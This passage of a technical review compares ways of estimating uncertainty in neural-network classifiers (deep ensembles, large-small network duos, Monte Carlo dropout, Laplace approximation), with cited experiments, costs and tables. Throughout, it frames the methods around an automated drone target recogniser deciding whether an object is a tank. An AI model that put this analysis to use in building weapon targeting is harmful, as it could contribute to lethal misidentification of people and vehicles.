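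The proof assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities exactly and that only one setting of the weights does so. Neural networks break the second assumption, as the swapped units show, so the evidence for the explanation is mainly experimental. The explanation also implies that an ensemble leaves out the uncertainty that comes from which images the developers happened to collect. That could be a serious omission for a recogniser trained on a few thousand radar images.

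### What each extra member costs and adds

Storage and the number of forward passes grow in proportion to the number of members. Energy grows more slowly because the computer prepares each frame only once. Based on measurements from the fruit-counting test, running five detectors in turn would use about 0.23 joules per frame above idle, 2.7 times as much as a single detector.

Each added member needs as much computing as the last but improves the result less. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles of one to ten networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column of the table gives each ensemble's reduction in errors as a share of the reduction achieved with ten members.

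| Members | Images misclassified (%) | Negative log-likelihood | Share of the ten-member gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 0.959 | 0 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 0.867 | 49 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 0.836 | 70 |
| 5 | 19.1 | 0.809 | 88 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 0.789 | 100 |

Adding the second network reduced the error by 1.7 percentage points, and adding the tenth reduced it by 0.05. A drone with time for only two or three passes per frame would therefore get much of the benefit from a small ensemble, at least on images like those in the training set.

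The point at which extra members stop helping depends on the task. McAfee and Barnes trained ensembles of 100 networks to forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, in simulated climate data. Accuracy and the quality of the probabilities improved until an ensemble had about 10 to 20 members, then levelled off.

When memory is limited, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the ensemble's predictions so that only that network has to run on the device. If the network learns only the averaged probabilities, its output no longer shows whether the members disagreed. Some versions of distillation also teach the network to reproduce the spread, but McAfee and Barnes report that these struggle to capture the rise in epistemic uncertainty away from the training data. In other designs, the members share most of their weights.

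### Could one larger network do as well?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that an ensemble's benefits are the ordinary benefits of a better model, and that a single larger network can provide them too.

Their argument uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, added up over the classes. A lower score is better. If one member gives 99 per cent to tank and 1 per cent to truck, the other gives the reverse, and the object is a tank, the first member scores 0.0002 and the second 1.9602. Their mean score is 0.9802, while the averaged prediction of 50/50 scores 0.5. The improvement is 0.4802, which equals the variance of the members' probabilities added up over the two classes. This equality always holds, whatever the true class. So disagreement measures how much averaging improves on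 the members' mean score, and Abe and colleagues asked whether it measures anything more.

They first tested whether disagreement reveals changed conditions. They trained 13 ensembles of five networks on standard photographs and tested them on images of the same classes from other collections, or with added blur, fog and similar damage. As expected, disagreement was higher on the changed images, but the individual networks' predictions were also less certain. Among images for which the individual predictions were equally uncertain, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and changed images. Disagreement therefore added little to what the members' own probabilities already showed.

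A second test compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks, a common design, with one wider network that had nearly the same Brier score. It measured how much each improved on a single ResNet-18 for each photograph. The improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar photographs and 0.76 on a newly collected set, so the ensemble and the wide network mostly helped on the same images. The improvements from two ensembles of equal quality were about as closely correlated.

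They also compared ensembles with 137 single networks on CIFAR-10 and 78 on ImageNet. A single network's accuracy on familiar images predicts its accuracy on changed images quite well, and ensembles followed the same trend. An ensemble did better on changed images than one of its members did, but no better than a single network that was equally accurate on familiar images.

Abe and colleagues note that a single network often needs about as many weights as all the members of the ensemble it matches combined, so it may save little memory. They add that training such a network is not always straightforward, whereas an ensemble improves almost any existing design. A larger network can also be more overconfident, as the comparison of 5-layer and 110-layer networks showed. All the changed test sets contained the same classes as the training data, so the results apply more to a known tank in fog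 than to a vehicle missing from the recogniser's list.

Later theoretical work on simplified models supports the objection, showing that an ensemble and a single model with the same total number of weights perform almost equally well when every member has more than enough weights to fit its data. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, accept that the improvements are correlated but argue that ensembles and larger models work by different mechanisms. They also point out that the variance argument explains only why an ensemble beats its *average* member, when in practice it often beats every member. They attribute this to the members' predictions differing on individual images but following the same overall distribution.

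McAfee and Barnes trained three ensembles of 100 ResNet-18 networks each, on simulated climate data that ended in 1949, 2024 or 2098. From three months of ocean temperatures, heat content and winds, the networks predicted which of four states the Pacific would be in for each of the next 24 months. Averaged over all 24 forecasts, each ensemble outperformed every one of its 100 members, so training many networks and keeping only the best would not have matched the ensemble. But all the networks had the same design, so the experiment does not test whether a single larger network would have done as well.

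In the same experiment, the networks' forecasts got worse and their disagreement rose as simulated warming changed the climate after about 2040. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, however, the members' own average uncertainty fell slightly. At that range, disagreement was a sign of the worsening forecasts and the members' own uncertainty was not, which is the opposite of what Abe and colleagues found with photographs. The outcome McAfee and Barnes studied was hard to predict even under familiar conditions, and grainy radar images may resemble that case more than clear photographs do. But the rise in disagreement is an average over many simulated months, and a weapon would need a usable signal from one image or a short series of them.

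Ensembles can also be underconfident. For forecasts up to three months ahead, the best single climate network had a better negative log-likelihood than the ensemble, although the ensemble was more accurate. The top probability after averaging can never exceed the average of the members' top probabilities. So if the members are well calibrated and averaging improves accuracy, the ensemble's confidence will be too low. Temperature scaling of the averaged probabilities corrected most of this underconfidence. An operator who sets an abstention threshold on an uncorrected ensemble would reject some reliable identifications.

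### Members that share a pretrained start

Many developers no longer train image networks from random weights. They download a network already trained on a very large collection of pictures and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own, smaller set. Five detectors fine-tuned from the same download start from the same weights, apart from any newly added layers, so they lack the main source of variety that Fort and colleagues identified.

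To test whether two networks are in the same basin, researchers gradually shift the weights from one network's values to the other's and measure the loss along the way. If the loss stays low throughout, the networks share a basin. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), copies of a network that separate after a certain point early in training stay in the same basin, even if they then train on the images in different orders. A pretrained network is usually far past that point.

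Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) of the German Aerospace Center compared the errors of networks from the same basin and from different basins in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, using satellite images and standard test sets. Networks from the same basin made the same mistakes more often, and an ensemble cannot reveal mistakes that all its networks share.

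Two copies of a network that start from the same weights can still end up in different basins. Hepburn and colleagues found this in copies trained on different data, such as images from different light frequencies, especially when training used small batches of images or large steps. The starting weights were random, though, so the result may not carry over to pretrained networks that receive only a little fine-tuning.

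The success of weight averaging is further evidence that fine-tuned networks stay close together. In *Asymmetric Duos*, Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025) fine-tuned 32 copies of one pretrained network with different training settings, then averaged the weights of a selection of them into a single network that performed better than a standard one. This works only if the copies are in the same basin, because a point halfway between two basins usually has a high loss. The paper also cites evidence that an ensemble of fine-tuned copies brings much smaller gains than one trained from scratch. The benefit of using five networks in a detector therefore depends on whether they were trained from scratch or fine-tuned from the same pretrained network.

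### Pairing a large network with a small one

Asymmetric Duos are a cheaper arrangement of two networks. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss combine a large network with a much smaller one of a different design, which they call a sidekick. The two have separate pretraining, so they don't share a starting point. The duo adds their raw scores $f$ with a weight $T$ for each network, and softmax turns the sum into probabilities:

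$$f_{\text{duo}}(x) = T_{\text{large}}\, f_{\text{large}}(x) + T_{\text{small}}\, f_{\text{small}}(x)$$

The developers fit the two weights in seconds, using images held back from training. If the small network doesn't help, its weight can fall to zero, leaving only the large network's output.

Suppose the large network scores tank 3 and truck 1, which alone would give tank a probability of 88 per cent. The large network's scores have a weight of 0.8 and the small network's 0.4. If the small network scores tank 2 and truck 0, the weighted sums are 3.2 and 0.8, and the probability of a tank rises to 92 per cent. If it scores tank 0 and truck 2, the sums are 2.4 and 1.6, so the answer is still "tank" but its probability falls to 69 per cent.

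Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss tried this with four large networks and many small ones on five sets of test photographs, two of which contained changed conditions. In one possible pairing, the large network has 89 million weights and needs 15 billion arithmetic operations per image, and the small one has 9 million weights and needs 1.6 billion. Adding the small network therefore increases computation by about 11 per cent and storage by about 10 per cent, while adding a second copy of the large network would double both.

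Duos that added 10 to 20 per cent to the computation were consistently more accurate than the large network alone. With even smaller sidekicks, accuracy sometimes dropped slightly. At every size tested, the duo's uncertainty scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than the large network's did. To check that higher accuracy was not the only cause, the researchers kept the large network's answers and took only the confidence from the duo. Most of the benefit remained. Duos could also answer more of the images while keeping accuracy at 98 per cent, which is close to what an abstaining recogniser has to do. Calibration hardly changed, because temperature scaling had already corrected the large networks.

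The fitted weights were essential. With equal weights, a duo with a very small sidekick could do clearly worse than the large network alone.

The experiments tested whether a duo's uncertainty score detects its mistakes on known classes, but not whether it detects objects from unknown classes. The score is one minus the duo's top probability, so it also cannot distinguish an ambiguous image from an unfamiliar object, which mutual information is meant to do.

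The savings matter most for large networks. At 16 bits per weight, a second copy of the 89-million-weight network takes 178 MB and the sidekick only 18 MB. A full second copy of a compact recogniser such as MobileNetV2 is already small. A sidekick a tenth of its size might be too weak to help, and might take more than a tenth of the time to run, because very small networks often leave much of a graphics processor idle.

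## What does Monte Carlo dropout give up by storing only one network?

Monte Carlo dropout gets many predictions from one set of weights by switching off different units at random in each forward pass. It needs no more memory for weights than an ordinary network, and many existing networks can use it without retraining. But it needs many passes, and all the networks it samples are versions of a single trained one.

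### From a training technique to an uncertainty estimate

Engineers first used dropout to stop networks from memorising their training data. Each time the network processes a training image, the software sets each unit's output in certain layers to zero with a fixed probability, the dropout rate $r$. It multiplies the surviving outputs by $1/(1-r)$ to keep each unit's average output the same. Since any unit may be missing, training favours weights that spread the evidence for a class over many units. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, so the network gives the same answer to the same image every time.

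Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

1. The developers train one network with dropout in the usual way.
2. In use, the software draws a random mask, which determines the units to switch off, and runs the image through the network.
3. It repeats this $M$ times with the same image and a new mask each time.
4. It averages the class probabilities and takes the differences between passes, measured by their variance or by mutual information, as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

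If $\hat w$ stands for the trained weights and $\hat w \odot z_m$ for the same weights with mask $z_m$ applied, the average is

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \hat w \odot z_m)$$

The passes disagree more when a prediction depends on few units. Suppose the score for "tank" is the sum of contributions from four units. A familiar tank gets 1 from each unit, while an odd object gets 4 from one unit and nothing from the rest. With dropout off, both score 4. At a dropout rate of 25 per cent, the tank's score has a standard deviation of about 1.2. The odd object scores 5.3 after rescaling in three quarters of the passes and 0 in the others, a standard deviation of about 2.3. An unlisted armoured vehicle that activates many of the same units as a tank would get a small spread and look familiar.

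### The Bayesian argument

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that this procedure approximates Bayesian inference. Their starting point is variational inference, which replaces the intractable posterior $p(w \mid D)$ with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions $q(w)$. Finding the closest member means minimising

$$-\sum_{n}\int q(w)\,\log p(y_n \mid x_n, w)\,dw \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

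The sum measures how badly networks drawn from $q$ fit the training images, and the last term measures how far $q$ is from the prior. For dropout, a draw from $q$ is the stored weights with a random set of units removed. If the software estimates each integral from a single random draw, the sum becomes the ordinary dropout training loss. The last term is approximately the usual penalty on large weights. Anyone who had trained a network with dropout and that penalty had therefore already fitted an approximate posterior and only had to sample from it.

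The full result concerns a deep Gaussian process, a layered statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. The result assumes dropout before every layer of weights.

Gal and Ghahramani also tried the method on a small digit-recognition network, using 12 images of a handwritten 1 at successive rotations. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For images in the middle of the series, the probability of the predicted digit could vary over almost the whole range from 0 to 1 across 100 passes, so a confident 5 from a single pass was unreliable.

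### One network in memory, many passes

The number of passes varies widely. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 to draw smooth plots but thought far fewer could give a reasonable estimate, and showed an example with 10. Fan, Ferianc and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance FPGA-based Accelerator for Bayesian Neural Networks*, tried between 3 and 100. Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori (2024), in *Tiny Deep Ensemble*, say about 100 is usual and cite a network of only six layers that needed up to 94. For continuous monitoring of the heart or brain, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2023) warns that a hundredfold increase in computation can be prohibitive.

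Averaging more passes reduces the random error introduced by the dropout masks. If a class probability varies between passes with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average has a random error of about 0.06 with 10 passes and 0.02 with 100. With few passes, a system with a fixed abstention threshold could accept an image on one attempt and reject it on the next.

On the Jetson Orin Nano that ran the fruit detector, 10 passes one after another would take about 62 ms and 100 would take 617 ms, during which a camera delivers 18 more frames. The small classifier would need 12 ms for 10 passes and 123 ms for 100. Compared with an ensemble of five such classifiers, dropout would save only about 30 MB of memory, which is plentiful on this module, while using more time, which is scarce. The memory saving matters more for networks so large that five copies would not fit.

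Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run at the same time, so the running time need not grow. This requires a processor with enough idle capacity. The Jetson Orin running the robot-control model nearly had enough for a batch of five, but not for a batch of twenty.

Two other designs avoid repeated passes. *Defensive Perception* (2023) runs one dropout pass per video frame and measures the spread of the outputs over successive frames. The paper found that dropout rates up to 40 per cent added less than 1 per cent error in a network that labels every pixel of a road scene. The view from a fast-moving drone changes between frames, however, so some of the spread would come from that change rather than from dropout. *FoMo X* (2026) trains an extra output to predict the spread that repeated passes would have produced. Because that output is learned from data, it may fail on unfamiliar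 inputs, where it is most needed.

### Repeating only the last layers

If only the last layers use dropout, the earlier layers give the same result in every pass, so the software can compute them once, store the result and repeat only the rest. If the repeated layers account for 5 per cent of the work, thirty passes take as much computation as $0.95 + 30 \times 0.05 = 2.45$ full passes. For the fruit detector, that would be about 15 ms instead of 185. *Fast Monte Carlo Dropout and Error Correction for Radio Transmitter Classification* (2020) applies this to a network with 16 convolutional layers, which search the input for local patterns, and uses dropout only in the final layer. Ahmed and colleagues caution that the later layers of image networks can hold most of the weights, which limits the saving when several of them need repeating.

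Fan and colleagues measured how much the shortcut reduces quality. They ran a slimmed-down ResNet-18, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. They also fed the network random noise, for which a good method should produce an entropy near 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten classes.

| Layers with dropout | Passes | Time (ms) | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Entropy on noise (bits) |
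|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 3 | 0.47 | 92.8 | 4.85 | 0.52 |
| Last layer | 8 | 0.50 | 92.9 | 4.74 | 0.55 |
| Last two thirds | 3 | 1.20 | 90.0 | 1.08 | 1.51 |
| Last half | 100 | 32.04 | 91.1 | 2.74 | 1.83 |

With dropout in the last layer only, going from three passes to eight took almost no extra time and barely changed the entropy. Three passes with dropout in two thirds of the layers nearly tripled the entropy, but added 0.7 ms and lowered accuracy by almost 3 points. In this test, the position of the dropout mattered more than the number of passes. However, the entropy varied considerably between repeated runs, and the test used noise, which is much easier to recognize as unfamiliar than a vehicle outside the network's classes.

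The best place for dropout also depends on how the input has changed. In *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024) tested several arrangements on single objects cut out of road scenes. Dropout in the layers that extract visual features helped most in rain, while dropout in the last layers worked better for fog and unusual objects. The developers of a target recogniser cannot know in advance which of these conditions a drone will meet. Also, if the early layers turn an unlisted vehicle into nearly the same features as a listed one, dropout in later layers cannot restore the difference.

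*Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) provides some evidence for using dropout only in later layers. Its method learns a separate dropout rate for each layer during training. In a network for handwritten digits, the rates in the first two hidden layers fell to zero, so dropout there served no purpose. This happened only when the training set was large relative to the network, and a few thousand radar images may be too few for the same result.

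### More data need not reduce the spread

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as relevant data accumulate. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that dropout's spread need not fall, and *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) restated the objection as a short proof. Dropout training minimises an average loss. Duplicating every training example leaves that average unchanged, so neither the solution nor the spread changes. A Bayesian calculation that counted the copies as new observations would give a lower uncertainty.

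Ordinary dropout training does not tie the spread of a network's predictions to the amount of data, as a model with one unit shows. Suppose the unit has to learn a quantity from noisy measurements that average 1. At a dropout rate of 50 per cent, the average squared error is lowest when the unit outputs 1 while it is on, and its output is 0 while it is off. The standard deviation of the output is therefore 0.5 after either a hundred measurements or a million. If the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, and nothing else is known beforehand, the Bayesian standard deviation is 0.1 after a hundred measurements and 0.001 after a million. A large network can soften the effect by sharing the prediction among many units.

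Gal, Hron and Kendall conceded that a fixed dropout rate is a "degeneracy", and *Concrete Dropout* is largely a response to it. Their training objective pushes the rates towards 50 per cent when data are scarce and lets them fall as data accumulate. When they increased a synthetic dataset from 10 to 10,000 examples, the rates fell from nearly 50 per cent to between 20 and 40, and the spread shrank. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, proves that for a linear model with unlimited data, the best rate goes to zero and the spread disappears. Osband and colleagues reply that learning the rates does not guarantee how quickly the estimate improves or how close it gets to exact inference. Gal's chapter also reports a case where a rate of 50 per cent did better on the objective, although the network predicted better without dropout.

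According to *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021), users usually pick a dropout rate such as 50 per cent or try a range of rates instead of learning one. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) tried a range, found the highest accuracy at rates between 8 and 18 per cent, and chose 12.5 per cent. The rate that gives the highest accuracy does not necessarily give the most reliable uncertainty estimates. When dropout acts just before the final scores, their variance for given weights is proportional to $r/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the dropout rate, so their standard deviation at 50 per cent is three times that at 10 per cent. Training can offset this difference by adjusting the weights. In one of Gal and Ghahramani's experiments, networks with rates of 10 and 20 per cent ended up with almost the same uncertainty.

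### Samples around one solution

Every sampled network is the same trained network with some units switched off. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes that dropout masks make the predictions more varied but do not explore the possible weights well enough to represent the posterior. This is a serious drawback if the main strength of a deep ensemble is that its members reach different solutions.

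Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, compared dropout with two Bayesian benchmark methods on a curve-fitting task with a gap in the middle of the training data. The benchmarks' uncertainty widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but dropout's stayed about the same everywhere. In a two-dimensional version with 10,000 training points, dropout made large errors in a region with no training data, yet its predictions were no more spread out there than elsewhere. Combining dropout networks trained from several random starts restored much of the missing uncertainty, but this requires training and storing an ensemble.

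Gal and Ghahramani had found the opposite. When they extended a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide into the future, the spread of their ReLU network's predictions grew with distance from the data. Their networks had 1,024 units per layer, compared with 32 in the one-dimensional test by Djupskås and colleagues. Gal's chapter recommends large models so that the spread grows in this way, so size may explain part of the conflict. Neither result comes from an image classifier.

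### Is it Bayesian?

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that MC dropout is essentially not Bayesian. They consider a version that drops individual weights. If a model has two weights with trained values of 2 and 3, dropout can produce only four models: (2, 3), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0). The approximate posterior puts all its probability on those four points. Training chooses only the first point, and the other three follow from it, whatever the true posterior looks like. They also fitted a model with ten weights to data for which they knew the true model. None of the 1,024 combinations dropout could produce matched it, so dropout gave the true model a probability of zero.

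They suggest reading dropout as a change to the model itself. On this reading, dropout adds a prior belief that many weights are zero, then draws the masks from that prior without updating it on the data. This also explains Osband's objection, because more data cannot make the masks less random.

The zero probability is a weaker criticism of dropout, because a deep ensemble is also a finite set of spikes and would almost certainly miss the exact truth too. A stronger criticism is that dropout's spikes all derive from one fitted set of weights, whereas an ensemble fits each of its members to the data separately.

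### The case for a cheap heuristic

Monte Carlo dropout can be useful even if it is not a faithful Bayesian approximation. Li, Ouermi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the dispute in *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* but still call dropout valuable in many applications. On ten standard sets of numerical data, Gal and Ghahramani's dropout networks assigned more probability to the true values than two purpose-built Bayesian methods did. Some later evidence against dropout was unsound. *On the Importance of Strong Baselines* (2018) identified four newer methods whose developers had compared them with dropout results obtained under different experimental conditions.

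A recogniser may not need exact uncertainties to decide when to abstain. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that dropout confined mutual information to a narrow range, but that this might be good enough when only the order of the scores matters. A recogniser that rejects the most uncertain tenth of its images needs only the order. But a spread as flat as the one Djupskås and colleagues observed would not rank unfamiliar objects as the most uncertain. Developers would also have to reset any fixed threshold after changing the dropout rate.

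### Networks trained without dropout

Monte Carlo dropout is convenient only if the network was trained with dropout. If it was not, developers can insert dropout layers and retrain it, as the researchers did for the astronomical spectra. They can also add dropout to the finished network without retraining, but then the Bayesian argument no longer applies, because training never fitted the weights to work with units missing. Removing units may make correct answers wrong, and part of the spread in the network's predictions then reflects that damage.

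Djupskås and colleagues nevertheless got a better result this way in one of their curve-fitting tests, which combined networks from several random starts. The networks trained without dropout gave an uncertainty closer in shape to the Bayesian benchmarks than those trained with it. The different starts probably contributed much of that uncertainty, so the test only weakly supports switching dropout on in a single finished recogniser.

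## What can a Laplace approximation add to a network that is already trained?

A Laplace approximation takes one trained network and estimates how far its weights could change before it stopped fitting the training data. It doesn't need a second network or dropout layers. Developers can apply it to a recogniser they already use or have downloaded, as long as they have suitable training images. The version that needs the least computation adds very little time to a prediction.

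The mathematics goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace in the 18th century, and David MacKay proposed it for neural networks in 1992. Ensembles and dropout later became much more popular. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) attributed this to a belief that the Laplace approximation needed a lot of computation, was hard to program and gave less accurate results. They released software that applies it to an existing network in a few lines of code. *laplax* (2025) does the same for another programming framework.

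### From curvature to a spread of weights

Training minimises a loss $L(w)$, usually the sum of the misfit on every image and a penalty on large weights. Up to an additive constant, this loss is the negative log of the posterior probability, so $p(w \mid D) \propto e^{-L(w)}$. The approximation then takes three steps.

1. Training ends at weights $\hat w$ at the bottom of a basin in the loss, which is a peak of the posterior. These weights become the centre of the distribution.
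2. Close to the bottom, the loss is roughly a parabola. The slope there is zero, so only the curvature matters:

$$L(w) \approx L(\hat w) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-\hat w)^\top H\,(w-\hat w)$$

3. Putting this parabola into $e^{-L(w)}$ gives a bell curve whose covariance is the inverse of the curvature:

$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat w,\, H^{-1})$$

The Hessian $H$ is a matrix with one entry for each pair of weights. Its inverse gives the variance of each weight and how the weights vary together. For a single weight, the standard deviation shrinks as the curvature grows, from 1 at a curvature of 1 to 0.1 at a curvature of 100.

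The curvature also depends on the amount of data:

$$H = \frac{1}{\gamma^2} I - \sum_{n}\nabla^2 \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \hat w)$$

Here $\gamma^2$ is the variance of the prior and $I$ is the identity matrix. Every training image adds a term to the sum, so more data normally make the bell curve narrower. In the earlier example of a single quantity measured many times, each measurement adds 1 to the curvature, and the Laplace approximation gives the exact Bayesian answer, which ordinary dropout did not produce.

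However, real basins are not parabolas. If the loss rises steeply on one side and gently on the other, a symmetrical bell curve gives too much probability to badly fitting weights on the steep side. The approximation also describes only one basin, while the members of a deep ensemble usually lie in several.

### Making the matrix small enough

A network with 9 million weights has a Hessian with 81 trillion entries, far too many to store or invert. The loss can also curve downwards in some directions, which would imply a negative variance. To avoid this, most implementations replace the exact Hessian with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature. It combines the effect of each weight on the raw scores with the curvature of the loss with respect to those scores.

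This matrix is just as large, so developers use one or more of these shortcuts:

- A diagonal approximation keeps one number per weight and treats the weights as independent.
- A Kronecker-factored approximation keeps the relationships within each layer and ignores those between layers. For a layer with $a$ inputs and $b$ outputs, it replaces a block of $a^2b^2$ entries with two small matrices, one of $a^2$ entries for the inputs and one of $b^2$ for the outputs.
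- A last-layer approximation keeps all the earlier layers at their trained values and puts a distribution only on the weights of the final layer.

Daxberger and colleagues' software combines the last-layer and Kronecker shortcuts by default. Suppose the final layer turns 512 features into scores for 10 classes. It has 5,120 weights, not counting 10 constant terms, and the covariance of those weights takes up the following space at 32 bits per entry.

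| Form of the covariance | Entries | Storage (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 5,120² = 26,214,400 | 105 |
| Kronecker factors | 512² + 10² = 262,244 | 1.0 |
| Diagonal | 5,120 | 0.02 |

The full matrix would be 14 times the size of the compiled MobileNetV2 classifier, and the Kronecker factors would be about a seventh of the classifier's size. An 8 GB Jetson module has room for either.

The full matrix may be worth storing. Daxberger and colleagues compared the three forms on a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. On familiar pictures, the Kronecker factors gave about as good a likelihood as the full matrix, and the diagonal form was slightly worse. In separating clothing from letters, digits and Japanese characters, the full matrix reached an AUROC of 0.876, while the Kronecker factors, at 0.836, scored only slightly higher than the diagonal form, at 0.832. The full matrix doubled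 the prediction time in this test, which used 100 random samples per prediction.

### One pass instead of many

The last layer calculates each raw score as a weighted sum of features. If the weights follow a bell curve and the features are fixed, the score also follows a bell curve, and its variance has an exact formula. The software can therefore calculate how much the score could vary without sampling many networks.

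With two classes, a single score $a$, the logit, determines the probability through the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$ and $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the last-layer weights, then

$$v = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x), \qquad p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

A logit of 4 with no variance gives 98 per cent confidence. With a variance of $v = 16$, dividing the logit by the square root, about 2.7, shrinks it to 1.48, and the confidence falls to 81 per cent. At $v = 100$ the confidence is 65 per cent. More variance moves the confidence towards 50 per cent but never past it, so the chosen class stays the same.

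Temperature scaling divides every image's scores by the same number, whereas the Laplace divisor is larger for images whose features the training data cover poorly. This also limits the near-certainty that Hein and colleagues proved ReLU networks can reach on extreme inputs. Suppose such an input makes all the features ten times as large, raising the logit from 4 to 40 and its variance from 16 to 1,600. An ordinary network would be practically 100 per cent confident. The formula gives 83 per cent, and enlarging the features further barely changes that figure because the logit and the square root grow at the same rate.

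For more than two classes, a similar formula divides each score by a square root that depends on that score's variance, then applies softmax. It ignores correlations between the scores. Dividing the scores by different amounts could change the predicted class, but the networks in Daxberger and colleagues' main tests kept their original accuracy.

The approximation adds little computation. With 512 features and Kronecker factors, finding the variances takes roughly 260,000 multiplications, while the sidekick network in the duo example needs 1.6 billion operations per image. Daxberger and colleagues measured almost the same prediction time with and without the default method. A system that needs mutual information can draw random scores from the bell curve and apply softmax to each draw. Sampling made prediction only about 20 per cent slower, because the network still ran just once.

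### The prior controls much of the uncertainty

Training data cannot narrow the bell curve in directions that no training image exercises. The variance in those directions is $\gamma^2$, the prior variance that the developers choose. Suppose an image activates a combination of features that never occurred in training, with a strength of 4. This adds $16\gamma^2$ to $v$. A confidence of 98 per cent then drops to 81 per cent if $\gamma^2 = 1$, but stays at 98 per cent if $\gamma^2 = 0.01$. The uncertainty reported for an unfamiliar object can therefore depend heavily on the value of $\gamma^2$, which is chosen before anyone has seen the object.

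Developers often choose the prior that gives the best likelihood on familiar images held back from training. Daxberger and colleagues cite evidence that this tends to leave the method overconfident on outliers. One remedy is to include some unfamiliar images in the tuning and reward high-entropy predictions on them, but the chosen prior may then suit those images better than the ones a drone meets. Another is to choose the prior that makes the training data most probable, which requires no held-back images.

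*Bayesian Optimization Meets Laplace Approximation for Robotic Introspection* (Humt, Lee and Triebel, 2020) applied a diagonal approximation to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and searched for settings that gave both high accuracy and low calibration error. Calibration error fell from 4.57 to 0.18 per cent, and accuracy rose from 93.3 to 93.6 per cent. However, each prediction averaged 30 sampled networks, and the comparison did not include temperature scaling, which might have removed much of the same error with one pass. The search also tuned the number that stands for the size of the training set, so the width of the bell curve no longer depended only on how much data the network had seen.

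### Unfamiliar objects with familiar features

A last-layer Laplace approximation has the same limitation as dropout in the last layers. The logit and its variance depend on the image only through the features, so an unlisted armoured vehicle with the same features as a tank gets exactly the tank's probability and uncertainty, whatever the prior or covariance. Each member of a deep ensemble learns its own features, so some members may still respond to the two vehicles differently.

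The results in *Laplace Redux* are consistent with this weakness. Daxberger and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on pictures of house numbers and scenes, and on photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. The table includes a second last-layer version with a full covariance matrix and a different curvature estimate.

| Method | Average confidence on unfamiliar images (%) | AUROC |
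|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.1 | 0.921 |
| Default Laplace | 69.0 | 0.922 |
| Laplace with full covariance | 55.7 | 0.924 |
| Ensemble of five | 65.4 | 0.940 |

Both Laplace versions made the network less confident about unfamiliar images, but they hardly improved its ability to tell them from familiar ones. A system that rejects images below a fixed confidence, say 70 per cent, would therefore reject more unfamiliar images. If its developers instead set the threshold to accept a certain share of familiar images, the Laplace approximation would probably help little. The ensemble improved the AUROC more than either Laplace version, although it reduced confidence less than the full-covariance version did.

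Daxberger and colleagues also compare their last-layer Laplace method, which scored an AUROC of 0.919 on house numbers, with Monte Carlo dropout, which scored 0.819 in another group's experiment. Their ordinary network scored 0.918 on the same task, so the Laplace approximation accounts for almost none of the gap.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from robotics. It studied a model with about 550 million weights that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The researchers added random noise to the weights of a copy of the model and used the disagreement between the two to predict failures on a real robot. The disturbed weights followed a bell curve centred on the trained weights, like a very rough Laplace approximation that ignores the curvature.

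The score averages the share of failures the method caught and the share of successes it left unflagged, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Disturbing only the later part of the model, which generates the movements, gave a score of at most 62 per cent. Disturbing both this part and the part that processes images and language raised the score to 68 per cent, close to the 70 per cent of two separately fine-tuned models with the same number of calculations. Confining the uncertainty to the later part therefore missed useful signs of failure, even though that part contains 97 million weights, far more than a single last layer.

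### Laplace against a second network

Römer and colleagues also tested a real last-layer Laplace approximation. The model attempted ten simulated household tasks, and a good uncertainty score would be highest for the tasks it failed most often. One score measured the disagreement between two fine-tuned copies of the model. The other replaced the second copy with a sample from the Laplace approximation. The score from the two fine-tuned copies ranked the tasks much better.

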